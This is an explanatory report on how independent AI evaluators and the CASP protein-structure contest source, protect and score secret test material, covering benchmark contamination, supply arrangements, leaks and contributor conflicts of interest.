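# Who supplies the secret test material for independent AI evaluators, and on what terms

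## What is secret test material, and who handles it?

Secret test material is anything an evaluator uses to test an AI system and keeps from both the system's developer and the public. It may be questions, their answers, laboratory measurements, or an environment in which the system has to act, such as a simulated computer network with a hidden file to find. Evaluators often get it from structural biologists, virologists, security specialists, mathematicians, or government bodies. Some of these contributors work for a fee and some for a share of the credit. Tests differ in what contributors may do with the material afterwards and in who else gets to see it.

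### Why a question seen in training measures little

Developers build a large AI model in stages. They start with pre-training, feeding billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound through a neural network, a web of simple connected units. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model on narrower material, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is useful as an estimate of how the model would do on similar tasks it has never seen. But much of the training data comes from the internet. If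 that data included the test tasks, the model may be reproducing stored answers, and its score is no longer a reliable estimate of how it would do on new tasks.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. One well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, once a standard programming benchmark. Its 500 problems came from bugs that programmers had reported and fixed in public code, so both the problems and the fixes were online from the start. OpenAI, which had selected the 500 from a larger set, later used its GPT-5 model to test whether its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recall them. All three reproduced fixes or problem text for certain tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares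 this to students seeing an exam beforehand. Such recall is good evidence that a model has seen the material, but it doesn't show how much that affected the model's score.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) deliberately exposed models to test answers to measure how much a leak raises their scores. Singh built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four candidate values to slot into a program. Only one value made the program work properly, and nothing in the task indicated which. Singh then trained two versions of each model, each on the right values for a different half of the tasks, so every task had an exposed score and an unexposed score. Unexposed versions got about 25% right, which is what guessing would give. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the gain, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained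 when Singh changed the structure of the database or interface around the same hidden fact. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on rewriting a leaked question to make it usable again. The models were fairly small, though, and each saw every leaked fact 64 times, so these figures should not be used to correct scores on other tests.

A cruder experiment used real benchmarks. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models (2025)* compares a small model trained on 15,000 clean examples with one trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks. The contaminated model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean one. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 61.2%. Training on a few thousand leaked items therefore raised the score more than half as much as training on eighty times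 as much clean data, with far less effort.

A model with web access can also look up answers during the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) counts this as contamination too. The evaluator can prevent it by cutting off internet access, but nobody can easily remove a question from a model that has already been trained on it.

### Three reasons for secrecy

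The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union, suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private to protect against contamination. Contamination is only one reason to keep test material secret, and the reason determines how long it must stay secret.

Sometimes the answer to a test question is secret because the people who found it have not yet published it. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a blind test held every two years since 1994. Entrants predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, which is public, while the laboratory that has measured the shape, or soon will, withholds the result. The secrecy normally ends when the structure is released. Under a special arrangement with CASP, the Protein Data Bank, the public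 archive for such structures, currently holds it back for eight weeks. After its release, the protein can no longer serve as a blind target, but scientists have a structure that would have become available even without the test.

A private exam works differently, because its authors know the answers and could publish them tomorrow. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks, using prompts that the industry consortium MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute had kept in reserve. No calendar date ends this kind of secrecy. It ends when the questions leak, when the owner releases them, or when the models have become so good that the questions no longer tell them apart. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the two kinds of wear into one formula for the power of a question to discriminate between models:

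d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the capability of the best current models, and φ is a curve that peaks where the two are equal. The variable z runs from 0 to 1 and represents exposure, either through training data or through a developer's tuning to the test's format. A fully exposed question has z = 1 and cannot distinguish between models, however hard it is. Secrecy keeps z low but does not affect c, so even an exam kept perfectly secret needs new, harder questions as models improve. The formula is an assumption of the paper's model, not a measured result. The paper's separate evidence that people who can write such questions are scarce comes from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour, so it deserves some caution.

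An evaluator can also release part of a test and keep the rest secret as a holdout set. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, recommends this because a model that does much better on the released part than on the hidden part has probably trained on the released questions. How much to hide is unsettled, but ISED leans towards a large share because a developer can use released questions to generate thousands of similar ones and train on those.

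The third reason for keeping test material secret is that it can be dangerous. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network may need detailed questions and answers about how to do so. Such material is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause serious harm if it spread. The questions alone can be hazardous, since a well-aimed one tells the reader which step matters. ISED would let vetted recipients with a legitimate need see such data, while the public would be told only how the evaluator made and checked it, perhaps with invented examples. Retiring the test does not remove the danger, because a question that every model now answers correctly is no longer useful for measurement but may be as dangerous as when it was written.

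These motives can conflict within a single test. To avoid contamination, the evaluator mainly has to keep the material from the developer. To contain a hazard, it has to keep the material from the public, but the developer may be the one outsider with a good reason to see it, because it has to repair the safeguard that failed. Showing the developer the failed questions helps with the repair but means the test can't be reused. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats this problem as unresolved. The institute wants to give companies enough information to trust its results and act on them without revealing its full method.

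Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as its successor, then audited the 731 public tasks. Five experienced engineers read each task that an automated filter had flagged, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 were broken. Some rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts the recommendation. Anyone could have done that audit because the tasks were public. When a test is private, only people with access to it can catch such mistakes, so Esposito and Zhang want live questions protected but the procedures for writing and checking them made public.

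### Who does what

Four roles recur in these evaluations. A contributor supplies material. An evaluator assembles the test, keeps it and scores systems on it. A developer makes the system under test. A funder pays for the test or the organisation that runs it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the first three fairly distinct in a programme it announced in July 2026. One track is for data providers, who submit original datasets from their own fields. Developers submit models, according to NIST's *FAQs*, and NIST runs them on the data in its own closed environment. In this method, called sequestered testing, the developer never receives the questions.

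More often, the evaluator sends its questions over the internet to a model on the developer's computers, so the developer receives every question. The AI Security Institute therefore wants non-logging guarantees, which are promises that the developer will keep no record of what the evaluator asked. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation (2025)* argues that researchers have mostly worried about protecting developers' models from evaluators and have often overlooked evaluators' need for privacy. The Google DeepMind pilot was an attempt to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions.

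The roles overlap in that same pilot. Singapore's institute, a government evaluator, also contributed prompts. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software, and its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges support from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. METR, a non-profit evaluator in the United States, is funded by donations. The companies whose models it has assessed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have also given it access to models and tokens (the units in which developers meter use), which makes them funders in kind.

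OpenAI has held more of these roles than most. It paid for the creation of SWE-bench Verified, ran its own models on it, tested competitors' models for contamination and then told the industry to stop using the benchmark. It now invests in privately authored tests such as GDPval, whose tasks come from professionals in various fields. A test that OpenAI commissions and keeps is secret from its rivals and the public but not from OpenAI, so it is not secret test material when it is used to test OpenAI's models. A reader who knows only that a test was "private" therefore doesn't know who had access to it. None of this proves any score wrong, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified counted against a benchmark it had paid for.

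### What a supply arrangement has to settle

In any field, a contributor and an evaluator need to agree on the same six matters. If they leave one out, whoever ends up holding the files will tend to decide it.

- Payment or credit. Money is one answer. CASP offered laboratories that lent structures to its 2024 round a part in writing the resulting papers, and NIST offers data providers careful measurements of leading models on their own data, without the trouble of running the test.
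- Ownership. This decides whether the contributor may publish a question later or sell it to a second evaluator, and whether a funder can demand a copy.
- Who sees the questions and who sees the answers. These are separate permissions. CASP shows its questions to everyone and guards the answers, while the evaluator of a weapons-related test may have to guard both, even from some of its own staff. The AI Security Institute divides its people into groups with named lists and gives access only to those who need it.
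- Permitted uses. Scoring a finished model is one use; choosing between versions of an unfinished one is another, and training is a third. A ban on training with the questions themselves still leaves a developer free to train on imitations of them, unless the agreement rules that out as well.
- Duration of secrecy. It may be a fixed number of weeks, the working life of the test, or indefinite. Publishing the score need not end it: CASP's 2024 terms let laboratories keep their experimental data confidential even after the assessors had used it.
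- Disclosure of funders. ISED asks evaluators to state their relationship with the developer, and METR undertakes to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could bias the work, that it cannot remove. Contributors get less attention. ISED's general call to signal conflicts in producing an evaluation could be read to cover a question-writer whom the developer also pays, but its specific advice concerns only the evaluator.

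## How does CASP get unpublished structures from laboratories?

Every structure CASP tests entrants on comes from outside scientists who measured it for their own research and agreed to keep it secret for some weeks. CASP calls each molecule it sets for prediction a target. In its first sixteen rounds, it obtained about 1,300 targets, an average of 81 a round. Its call for the 2026 round, CASP17, again offers contributors the chance to co-write papers for a special issue of a scientific journal, and lists no other incentive.

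### One target's path through CASP17

Suppose a laboratory has just worked out how an antibody binds to a protein on the surface of a virus. It may have used X-ray crystallography, which infers the shape from how a crystal scatters X-rays, or cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules with a beam of electrons. Both methods produce a file of coordinates giving the position of each atom, which CASP wants to borrow as the answer for its test.

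CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* list three ways for a laboratory to offer a structure. CASP prefers its own web form, which requires a one-time registration. The laboratory can also send an email with the protein's amino acid sequence and the date it expects to release the structure. The third way is through the Protein Data Bank, where structural biologists normally deposit their coordinates before publishing. If the depositor marks the entry as a "CASP target", the archive starts an eight-week hold and notifies CASP, so the laboratory doesn't have to contact CASP itself.

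Only people who have a structure, or are about to have one, can offer one to CASP. In its *Questions and Answers*, CASP turns away scientists who only want the entrants to model a protein they are curious about, and points them to free prediction software.

CASP17 took suggestions for structures until July 10, 2026, and promised an answer within three days. Once it accepts a structure, CASP asks the laboratory to block public access to all structural information about the protein until the prediction period for that target closes. This covers papers, preprints, database releases, conference material and pictures on the laboratory's web page.

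CASP then publishes the sequence. It posts new targets on working days at about 9:30 a.m. California time, with no more than three a day for servers (programs that return predictions without human help) and usually one or two for expert groups. Servers usually have 72 hours to return a prediction, and expert groups usually have two weeks.

CASP17 released complexes twice. A complex is a structure with several parts, such as an antibody bound to a viral protein. The first time, entrants received the sequences but had to work out the stoichiometry, which is the number of copies of each part, as a researcher facing an unfamiliar complex would. CASP then supplied the stoichiometry and reopened the target. Three days later it added a large set of ready-made models from a group called MassiveFold, which runs many variants of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure prediction program.

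CASP asks laboratories to keep a structure on hold for at least four weeks after submitting it, and each target stays open for two to four weeks. When CASP first tried the two-pass release in 2024, it could do so only where contributors had enough time. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was possible for 30 of 40 protein complexes. Laboratories can now obtain some RNA and DNA structures so quickly that CASP (2026) planned a shorter prediction window for them.

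The coordinates were due by September 1, so a laboratory could offer a structure it had not quite finished. They go to CASP's centre at the University of California, Davis, and to independent assessors, who reach confidential data through a password-protected site and may not enter the part of the contest they judge. Contributors may keep the coordinates confidential after that, but CASP prefers to give them to the entrants at the end of November, so that entrants can see how well they did and show slides at the conference. In 2026 the prediction season was over by September 11, and the results came out in Rome at the end of November.

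### What a contributor gains and risks

A contributor gets a publication and a good deal of free analysis. CASP has long published "target highlights" papers, in which the people who measured the structures write about their own proteins and judge the predictions. The eighth of these, *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* (Alexander, Follonier and colleagues, 2025), describes 12 proteins or groups of related proteins from the 2024 round, to which 56 laboratories contributed. Two companion papers cover the nucleic acids and the drug-like molecules.

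These accounts show what a laboratory can learn. Alessio d'Acapito and Cécile Breyton compared 63 groups' leading models with their own measurements of a long, stiff fibre that a virus called T5 uses to find its host bacterium. Thirty models correctly showed the fibre as straight, while 33 folded it back on itself, even though they often got the individual segments right. For another target, the machinery that a bornavirus uses to copy its genes, the contributors judged that 34 of 71 models would have led them to roughly the same biological conclusions as their own experiment. Rebecca DuBois provided three structures of antibodies bound to a protein from respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of severe illness in infants. Entrants predicted two of them well and failed on the third. DuBois considered two possible explanations, a longer antibody loop and a smaller area of contact, but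 her measurements ruled out both.

CASP predictions can help the laboratories that supply the structures. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that a CASP16 assessor compared models with the raw microscope data and suggested possible corrections to three of the measured structures. *Target highlights in CASP13* (Lepore, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, 2019), which covers an earlier round, reports that the team that contributed a human protein domain called KCTD8 H1 thought predictions as good as the ones it received could help laboratories decide which stretch of a protein to produce for an experiment.

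The drawback for contributors is mostly delay. There should be at least a month between offering a structure and releasing it, or eight weeks if it goes through the Protein Data Bank. The wait may not matter to a laboratory that is still writing its paper, but it could hurt one that is racing others. Several laboratories often work on the same protein, and most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. If a contributor holds back a preprint for CASP, a rival may post one in the meantime. CASP also publishes the sequence of each target, so rivals can learn that somebody has solved that molecule or is close to it.

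CASP's instructions contain no remedy for a contributor who loses such a race. It's hard to know how much this deters laboratories, because CASP's counts leave out those that decide against lending a structure. The offer of confidentiality after the assessment does at least help people who need more time. The highlights paper of October 2025 still listed no Protein Data Bank entry for the T5 fibre, more than a year after entrants had modelled it.

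### How the supply has changed

In its early rounds, CASP wrote to groups around the world that used crystallography or nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures structures in solution, and asked what they had. The work was slow. A typical group could offer one protein, and some targets were dropped because the laboratory didn't solve the structure in time, according to *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007).

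Structural genomics centres, which determined protein structures in bulk, became CASP's main source of targets. The largest American centres worked under the Protein Structure Initiative of the US National Institutes of Health. Structural genomics projects supplied more than half of the targets by CASP6, in 2004, and the vast majority in CASP7, two years later, when four centres sent in more than 20 sequences each.

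This was close to ideal for CASP. The centres had solved their structures before offering them, so none of those targets had to be dropped for lack of a structure. They also agreed to a fixed hold in the Protein Data Bank, the forerunner of today's eight-week hold. Moult and colleagues describe it as three weeks, while *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities* (Kryshtafovych, Prlic and colleagues, 2007) refers to a "4-week CASP hold". CASP shortened its prediction windows to fit within the hold. It had to cancel only four targets because their structures came out early, compared with 11 in CASP6.

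CASP could also be selective. In 2006 it received more than 150 sequences and used 104, passing its long-standing goal of 100 targets for the first time. Some entrants complained that this was too many, and opinion split roughly in half in a poll after the round. Groups running servers were probably happy with the number, but many others felt that a hundred proteins in three months left too little time for human thought. CASP decided to give expert groups a subset of 50 to 60 targets from the next round on.

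The arrangement was vulnerable because so much of the supply depended on a few centres and their funding. The Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) had ended by CASP12, in 2016, and the title of the contributors' paper on that round includes the words "first post-PSI CASP experiment". CASP went back to individual laboratories. In his review of the round, Moult counted 34 groups that provided targets, from which the organisers selected 82 structures.

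| Round | Structures suggested | Released to entrants | Assessed | Who contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP7 (2006) | over 150 | 104 | 95 | four centres supplied most |
| CASP12 (2016) | – | 82 | – | 34 groups |
| CASP13 (2018) | 75 | 75 | 67 | 36 groups in 14 countries |
| CASP15 (2022) | 103 | 98 | 93 | 48 groups in 14 countries |
| CASP16 (2024) | 103 | – | 101 | 56 groups in 15 countries |

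The numbers dipped after the centres left and then recovered, but CASP now needs many more contributors to reach them. Each group supplies about two structures, whereas a structural genomics centre once supplied twenty or more. The losses between the columns have more than one cause. In 2018 CASP cancelled eight targets, either because the laboratory had no structure by the time of the assessment or because relevant information had become public too soon. *Protein target highlights in CASP15* (Alexander, Durairaj and colleagues, 2023) reports that CASP cancelled five in 2022, all for lack of a structure. CASP therefore loses some targets by accepting offers of unfinished work, though not many.

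These totals count structures, while other CASP totals count targets. One structure can produce several targets because a complex may be released whole and again as separate parts, or in two passes. CASP13's 67 structures became 80 single-molecule targets and 42 multi-molecule ones. For CASP16, the CASP website lists "150+ targets" and the overview paper lists 101. Comparing rounds therefore requires checking what each total counts.

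Contributors increasingly use cryo-electron microscopy, which produced 7 of the 67 structures assessed in CASP13, 27 of the 93 in CASP15 and 49 of the 101 in CASP16. The technique works well for large assemblies, which are among the structures that prediction programs still get wrong. American groups remain the biggest source, with 46 of the 103 structures suggested for CASP16. British groups provided 16.

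### The drug companies' data

CASP16 also brought in a new kind of contributor. Most drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a particular protein, and chemists want to predict how such a molecule (a ligand) sits in the protein and how tightly it binds. Blind tests of these predictions existed before CASP took up the problem, but they had stopped running. CASP's first attempt, in 2022, mostly used ligands that occur in nature, such as the helper molecules of enzymes, and few of the ligands resembled drugs.

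For its 2024 round, CASP obtained four datasets from two companies, F. Hoffmann-La Roche and Idorsia Pharmaceuticals. A fifth protein, with one ligand, came from the Structural Genomics Consortium, which was also a major supplier for CASP7. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* (Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) lists what each supplier provided.

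| Protein | Contributor | Structures to predict | Binding strengths to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chymase | Roche | 17 | 17 |
| Cathepsin G | Roche | 2 | 0 |
| Autotaxin | Roche | 189 | 123 |
| Main protease of the COVID-19 virus | Idorsia | 25, later 20 | 0 |
| WDR55 | Structural Genomics Consortium | 1 | 0 |

In February 2025 the assessors learned that five of the 25 protease structures had been in the Protein Data Bank well before the entrants' deadline. They removed the five, which left 20 protease structures and 229 structures in all, and recalculated results that they had already presented at the conference.

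On May 5, 2024, CASP posted the protein sequences and the chemical formulas of the ligands for the company sets, and entrants had until July 21 to predict structures and binding strengths. On August 7, CASP gave entrants the measured structures of the Roche complexes that also had binding data and asked them to predict the binding strengths again. Having the measured structures didn't improve the predictions. The best ranking of binding strengths had a correlation of 0.42 with experiment, while measurement errors would limit even a perfect method to about 0.73.

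The CASP16 overviews don't explain why the companies agreed to share their data, or mention any contract. They say only that the organisers "obtained" or "secured" it. Scientists from Roche and Idorsia did get the kind of credit that academic contributors get, by writing a paper describing the datasets for the same journal issue. A company choosing prediction software would presumably also like to see it tried on its own compounds by people who can't have seen the answers, and with the older contests gone, CASP was one of the few places where that could happen.

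CASP entrants need a ligand's formula to predict how it binds, so a company that supplies structures has to reveal its molecules at the start. In the two-stage part of the contest, it also had to let outsiders see structures within about three months. Few companies would accept that for a drug they are still competing to develop. The structures they are willing to share are more likely to come from older projects or familiar proteins, and the CASP16 data fit that description. In their overview of the round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that all the company sets involve well-known drug targets for which the Protein Data Bank already held some structures with ligands, and they call the whole collection "relatively easy".

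Gilson and colleagues scored each complex's novelty by its closest match in the public archive, from 0 for nothing similar to 1 for a near-copy. The company complexes scored between 0.3 and 0.9. The Structural Genomics Consortium's protein, the only one of its kind, scored 0.0. Of the 229 structures, 189 are of a single enzyme, autotaxin, so a method that happens to suit autotaxin will look good overall. The results are therefore decent evidence about refining known compounds against known proteins, but they provide very little evidence about finding a new drug for a new protein.

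### Why suitable structures are getting scarcer

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many single proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Four years later, in CASP16, accuracy on single proteins had barely improved. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this to experimental error, which for most proteins is probably at least as large as the remaining gap between model and experiment. An ordinary protein therefore now makes a poor test question, even if its structure is secret. Esposito and Zhang distinguish this kind of wear from leakage.

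CASP has responded by asking for harder structures. Its rule of thumb for CASP17 is that a structure AlphaFold 3 can model well probably isn't difficult enough. A protein that CASP would have welcomed in 2018 is now likely to be turned down within three days. The organisers acknowledge that this makes a good set of targets harder to collect.

The remaining kinds of structure are scarce for different reasons. CASP17 listed antibodies and similar immune molecules, bound to the molecules they recognise, first among the structures it wanted. AlphaFold relies heavily on evolutionary clues, such as parts of two proteins that have changed in step over millions of years, and an antibody and the molecule it binds have no such shared history. CASP16 had eight complexes of this type, and entrants did poorly on three. RNA structures are scarce because laboratories produce few of them. The Protein Data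 Bank reported releasing only 116 structures made purely of RNA in 2024, and each is still costly to produce. CASP also wants molecules that switch between several shapes, which a laboratory has to measure in more than one state. It tried to collect a larger and more representative set of these for CASP16 but, by its own account, only partly succeeded, and the assessors had ten to work with.

CASP competes with model developers for structures of proteins bound to drug-like ligands. The developers of OpenFold3, another prediction program, are working with drug companies to train it on the companies' private structures, which will stay private. But a project called OpenBind hopes to measure 500,000 protein–ligand complexes within five years, and if even a small fraction went through CASP before publication, that would end CASP's shortage of these targets.

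The proteins CASP considers difficult don't always prove so in its own results. In its 2026 call, CASP asks for membrane proteins, viral proteins and large proteins. In recent rounds, entrants did as well on membrane proteins as on others, though that finding rests on just 15 cases and may not hold up. They did only slightly worse on viral proteins, although some of the very lowest scores were for viral proteins. Size mattered much more. Of the 21 pieces of protein in CASP16 for which even the best model scored below 90 on a 100-point accuracy scale, 18 came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids, the units that make up a protein chain. On this evidence, large proteins seem more likely to be difficult than membrane or viral ones.

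For CASP17 the organisers planned to release 50 to 100 targets, depending on what they could get. CASP (2026) counts 31 protein targets, 35 RNA targets and 5 that combine proteins with RNA or DNA. The total of 71 is within the planned range, and about half are RNA targets, for which structures are rare. The appeal for immune complexes evidently also brought in enough targets for CASP to rank entrants on them separately. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Xinhua news agency, name a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin as the winner in that category.

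Choosing targets that AlphaFold 3 predicts badly will make it score worse than it would on the proteins a typical biologist studies. Many of its competitors may also score worse, since most of the methods in CASP16 included some version of AlphaFold and probably share some of its weaknesses. A fall in average accuracy between CASP16 and CASP17 could therefore mean only that the organisers got the difficult structures they asked for.

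In CAPRI, a sister contest for protein complexes that shares targets with CASP, the assessors also run AlphaFold on a proposed target before accepting it, but they aim for a balance of easy and difficult cases. If the laboratory hasn't delivered its coordinates yet, they can't check the prediction, so they rely on AlphaFold's own confidence estimate. This is sensible, but a complex that AlphaFold gets wrong with high confidence would look easy, and a contest looking only for hard targets would turn it down. At that stage the contributor may be the only person able to spot the mistake, by running AlphaFold and comparing its prediction with the unpublished structure.

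## How does CASP cope when contributors, entrants and funders overlap?

A laboratory that has measured a protein could enter CASP, predict its own protein and score almost perfectly. Structural biology is a small field, and the same people often have several roles. Andrei Lupas and Marcus Hartmann of the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology contributed a structure to the 2020 round, CASP14, and also served as assessors. CASP17's scientific advisory board has seven members, including John Jumper of Google DeepMind and David Baker, whose group has competed in CASP. Google DeepMind also became a funder in 2025. CASP relies mainly on making entrants commit to their predictions before the answer is public, rather than on keeping all these people apart.

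### Deadlines and outside judges

CASP sets a deadline for each target based on the structure's expected release, and accepts no predictions after the deadline. In CASP7 (2006), the organisers issued an accession number for every prediction they accepted, to record which group had predicted what. A group could submit up to five models of a target, but the organisers told entrants that the one marked "model 1" would count most, so a group gained little by sending five different guesses.

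The main score is a fixed formula called GDT_TS. A computer lays the predicted backbone over the measured one as closely as it can. It then finds the percentage of amino acids that land within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom) and averages the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A model with percentages of 60, 80, 95 and 100 scores about 84. According to the CASP14 overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), models that score above 50 usually have the right overall fold, and those above 90 rival experimental structures. CASP publishes the predictions and scores, so anyone can redo the calculation once a structure is public.

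CASP's assessors use their own judgement as well as scores. In CASP7 the assessor of the hardest targets had to rank the best models by eye, and assessors may add measures of their own. This leaves room for favouritism, so CASP gives the job to outsiders, which Moult and colleagues describe as a way to keep the organisers' own biases out of the results. Entrants may not contact the assessors. The CASP7 assessors also didn't learn which groups they were judging until they had presented their results to each other and to the organisers. This anonymity is probably weak when one entrant is far ahead of the rest, as AlphaFold 2 was in CASP14.

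CASP's staff often don't have the answers either. The CASP17 timetable ended the modelling season on August 31, 2026, a day before contributors' coordinates were due. Some laboratories will have sent theirs sooner, but for the others, a friend at CASP's centre in California would have been no help to an entrant, because only the people who had measured the structure knew it.

### When a structure gets out early

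CASP cancels a target if its structure becomes public while entrants are still working on it, even if the contributor revealed it in a preprint.

Moult and colleagues called leaks "a particular problem" in CASP6. The fixed hold and shorter prediction windows in CASP7 reduced the number of targets lost to leaks from 11 to four. Entrants in CASP7 usually had three weeks to predict a structure, or 48 hours for automatic servers. The assessors discarded three more targets because the experimental structures were of poor quality.

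Early release seems to have remained a minor cause of cancellations, even though CASP now depends on dozens of separate laboratories. *Target highlights in CASP14* (Alexander, Lepore and colleagues, 2021) reports that 65 structures were offered for that round and eight were cancelled, all because the laboratory hadn't solved the structure in time. Unsolved structures also caused the cancellations in CASP15, though leaks contributed to those in CASP13.

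Cancellation works only if somebody notices the leak. In CASP16, five protease structures were already public, but nobody noticed until after the conference. Dropping them so late was easier in a contest with hundreds of structures than in one with ten. A private leak would be harder to catch. If a contributor showed a structure to a colleague who was competing, CASP would have little evidence except an unusually good prediction from that colleague's group.

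### Can a laboratory predict its own protein?

A laboratory that supplies a structure to CASP can apparently also enter predictions for it. Neither the registration rules nor the instructions to contributors forbid this, though contributors must keep the structure from the public. CASP17's announcement says "Participation is open to all", and CASP's *Registration Instructions* mainly restrict duplicate entries. The same people may normally register one regular group and one server group, and the organisers can disqualify extra groups whose methods aren't really different.

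It is hard to tell whether contributors, entrants and funders ever overlap. The CASP14 overview mentions no such overlap and no check for it. The contributors' papers show laboratories in a different role, judging other people's predictions for their proteins.

The possible gain depends on the size of the category. Suppose a group averages 80 points and submits a perfect model of its own protein. Its simple average rises by 0.4 points in a category of 50 targets and by 2.5 points in a category of eight, the number of immune complexes in CASP16. A rise of 2.5 points could easily change the order of closely matched groups. CASP is putting more weight on small, difficult categories, so the gap in the rules matters more than it used to. The organisers could close it by leaving out a group's score on any target that its members supplied.

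### When an entrant's model helps produce the answer

In CASP14, some contributors used AlphaFold 2's predictions to help finish solving their structures, which was a problem because CASP was trying to measure AlphaFold 2's accuracy against those structures.

In X-ray crystallography, a detector records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction, but it can't record the phases, meaning how far each wave is ahead of or behind the others. Researchers need the phases to calculate the structure. One solution is molecular replacement, in which they take a similar structure, fit it into the crystal by computer and use its phases to make a first map of where the atoms are. They then correct the map against the data. They can use a predicted structure instead of a similar one if it is accurate enough. But the first map tends to resemble the model used to make it, so an error in the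 model can remain in the finished structure.

Seven groups that offered targets to CASP14 had collected data but couldn't solve their structures. CASP would normally have abandoned those targets, but the organisers sent the groups AlphaFold 2's models, as Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues (2021) recount in *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-electron microscopy structure determination*. Four of the groups then solved their structures. The other three seem to have failed because their data were poor. Another laboratory used a model to correct a mistake in a structure it already had.

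| Protein | What the laboratory had before | Evidence that did not come from AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| FoxB, a bacterial protein involved in iron uptake | 60–70% of the backbone | signals from selenium and iron atoms in the crystals |
| RNA polymerase of the virus AR9 | about 90% of the structure, built by hand | cryo-electron microscopy and X-ray maps |
| Af1503, a receptor from a heat-loving microbe | one part solved, and the fold of another | clear data for the rest of the protein, including a metal ion |
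| Sia24, a bacterial enzyme | rough solutions based on known relatives | detailed X-ray data, and a similar result from known structures |
| TSP4, a viral tail protein | a finished structure with an error | a mismatch with the data that disappeared after the correction |

The contributors' accounts give good reasons to trust these answers. The FoxB team had already located the protein's two heme groups, which are iron-containing molecules, from its own measurements. AlphaFold 2's model correctly placed the amino acids that hold these groups, even though CASP had given entrants only the protein sequence. The team also left a loop of 17 amino acids out of its final structure because the data showed nothing there.

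The polymerase team found and corrected AlphaFold 2's errors in several places where the protein's parts touch. As a further test, it started again from the predicted models, using X-ray data from another crystal. The resulting map showed a piece of DNA that wasn't in any of the models, so it didn't merely reproduce the predictions. The final structure matched the one based on electron microscopy, though the two weren't fully independent, because AlphaFold 2's models had also helped complete the microscopy version.

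The paper reporting this has the contributors, CASP's organisers and the AlphaFold 2 team among its authors, so it isn't a disinterested account. Some of it still weakens earlier claims of difficulty. Steven Rees and Geoffrey Chang, who supplied Sia24, thought they would probably have solved it without AlphaFold 2. The paper also cites a separate analysis in which Randy Read and colleagues found that other groups' models would have worked for some of the targets.

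The four structures were a small share of the 52 that CASP received in time for assessment in CASP14. But they made up eight targets, because the polymerase was released as five, and the whole round had 68 single-protein targets. At least one of the eight seems to have served as a reference, since the overview praises the accuracy of models for a target with two hemes, which fits FoxB. Even if CASP scored all eight, AlphaFold 2 would have won without them, because another group beat it on only four targets in the entire round. Removing them would lower the share of targets on which AlphaFold 2 rivalled experiments from about two-thirds to roughly 60%, assuming that all eight were successes.

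A reference structure that started from an entrant's model is still a fair answer if the data could have shown the model to be wrong, as detailed X-ray data usually can. Crystallographers also keep a small part of their measurements out of the fitting, much like a holdout set, and test the finished structure against it. The polymerase team used this check on its second structure.

If the data are too blurred to choose between two arrangements of a loop and the contributor keeps the entrant's version, CASP would be scoring the entrant partly against its own prediction. A rival who placed the loop differently would lose points for no good reason. The risk is highest for the most difficult targets, which matter most. In CASP14, the large majority of targets in the most difficult category had low-resolution X-ray data or came from electron microscopy or NMR, whereas 90% of the easiest targets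 had higher-resolution X-ray data.

CASP can't prevent this by controlling who receives entrants' models, because AlphaFold is public and many contributors have probably used it before they offer CASP a target. The organisers' preference for structures that AlphaFold 3 gets wrong helps, perhaps by accident. If AlphaFold 3 predicts a target badly, the answer can't be a copy of its prediction.

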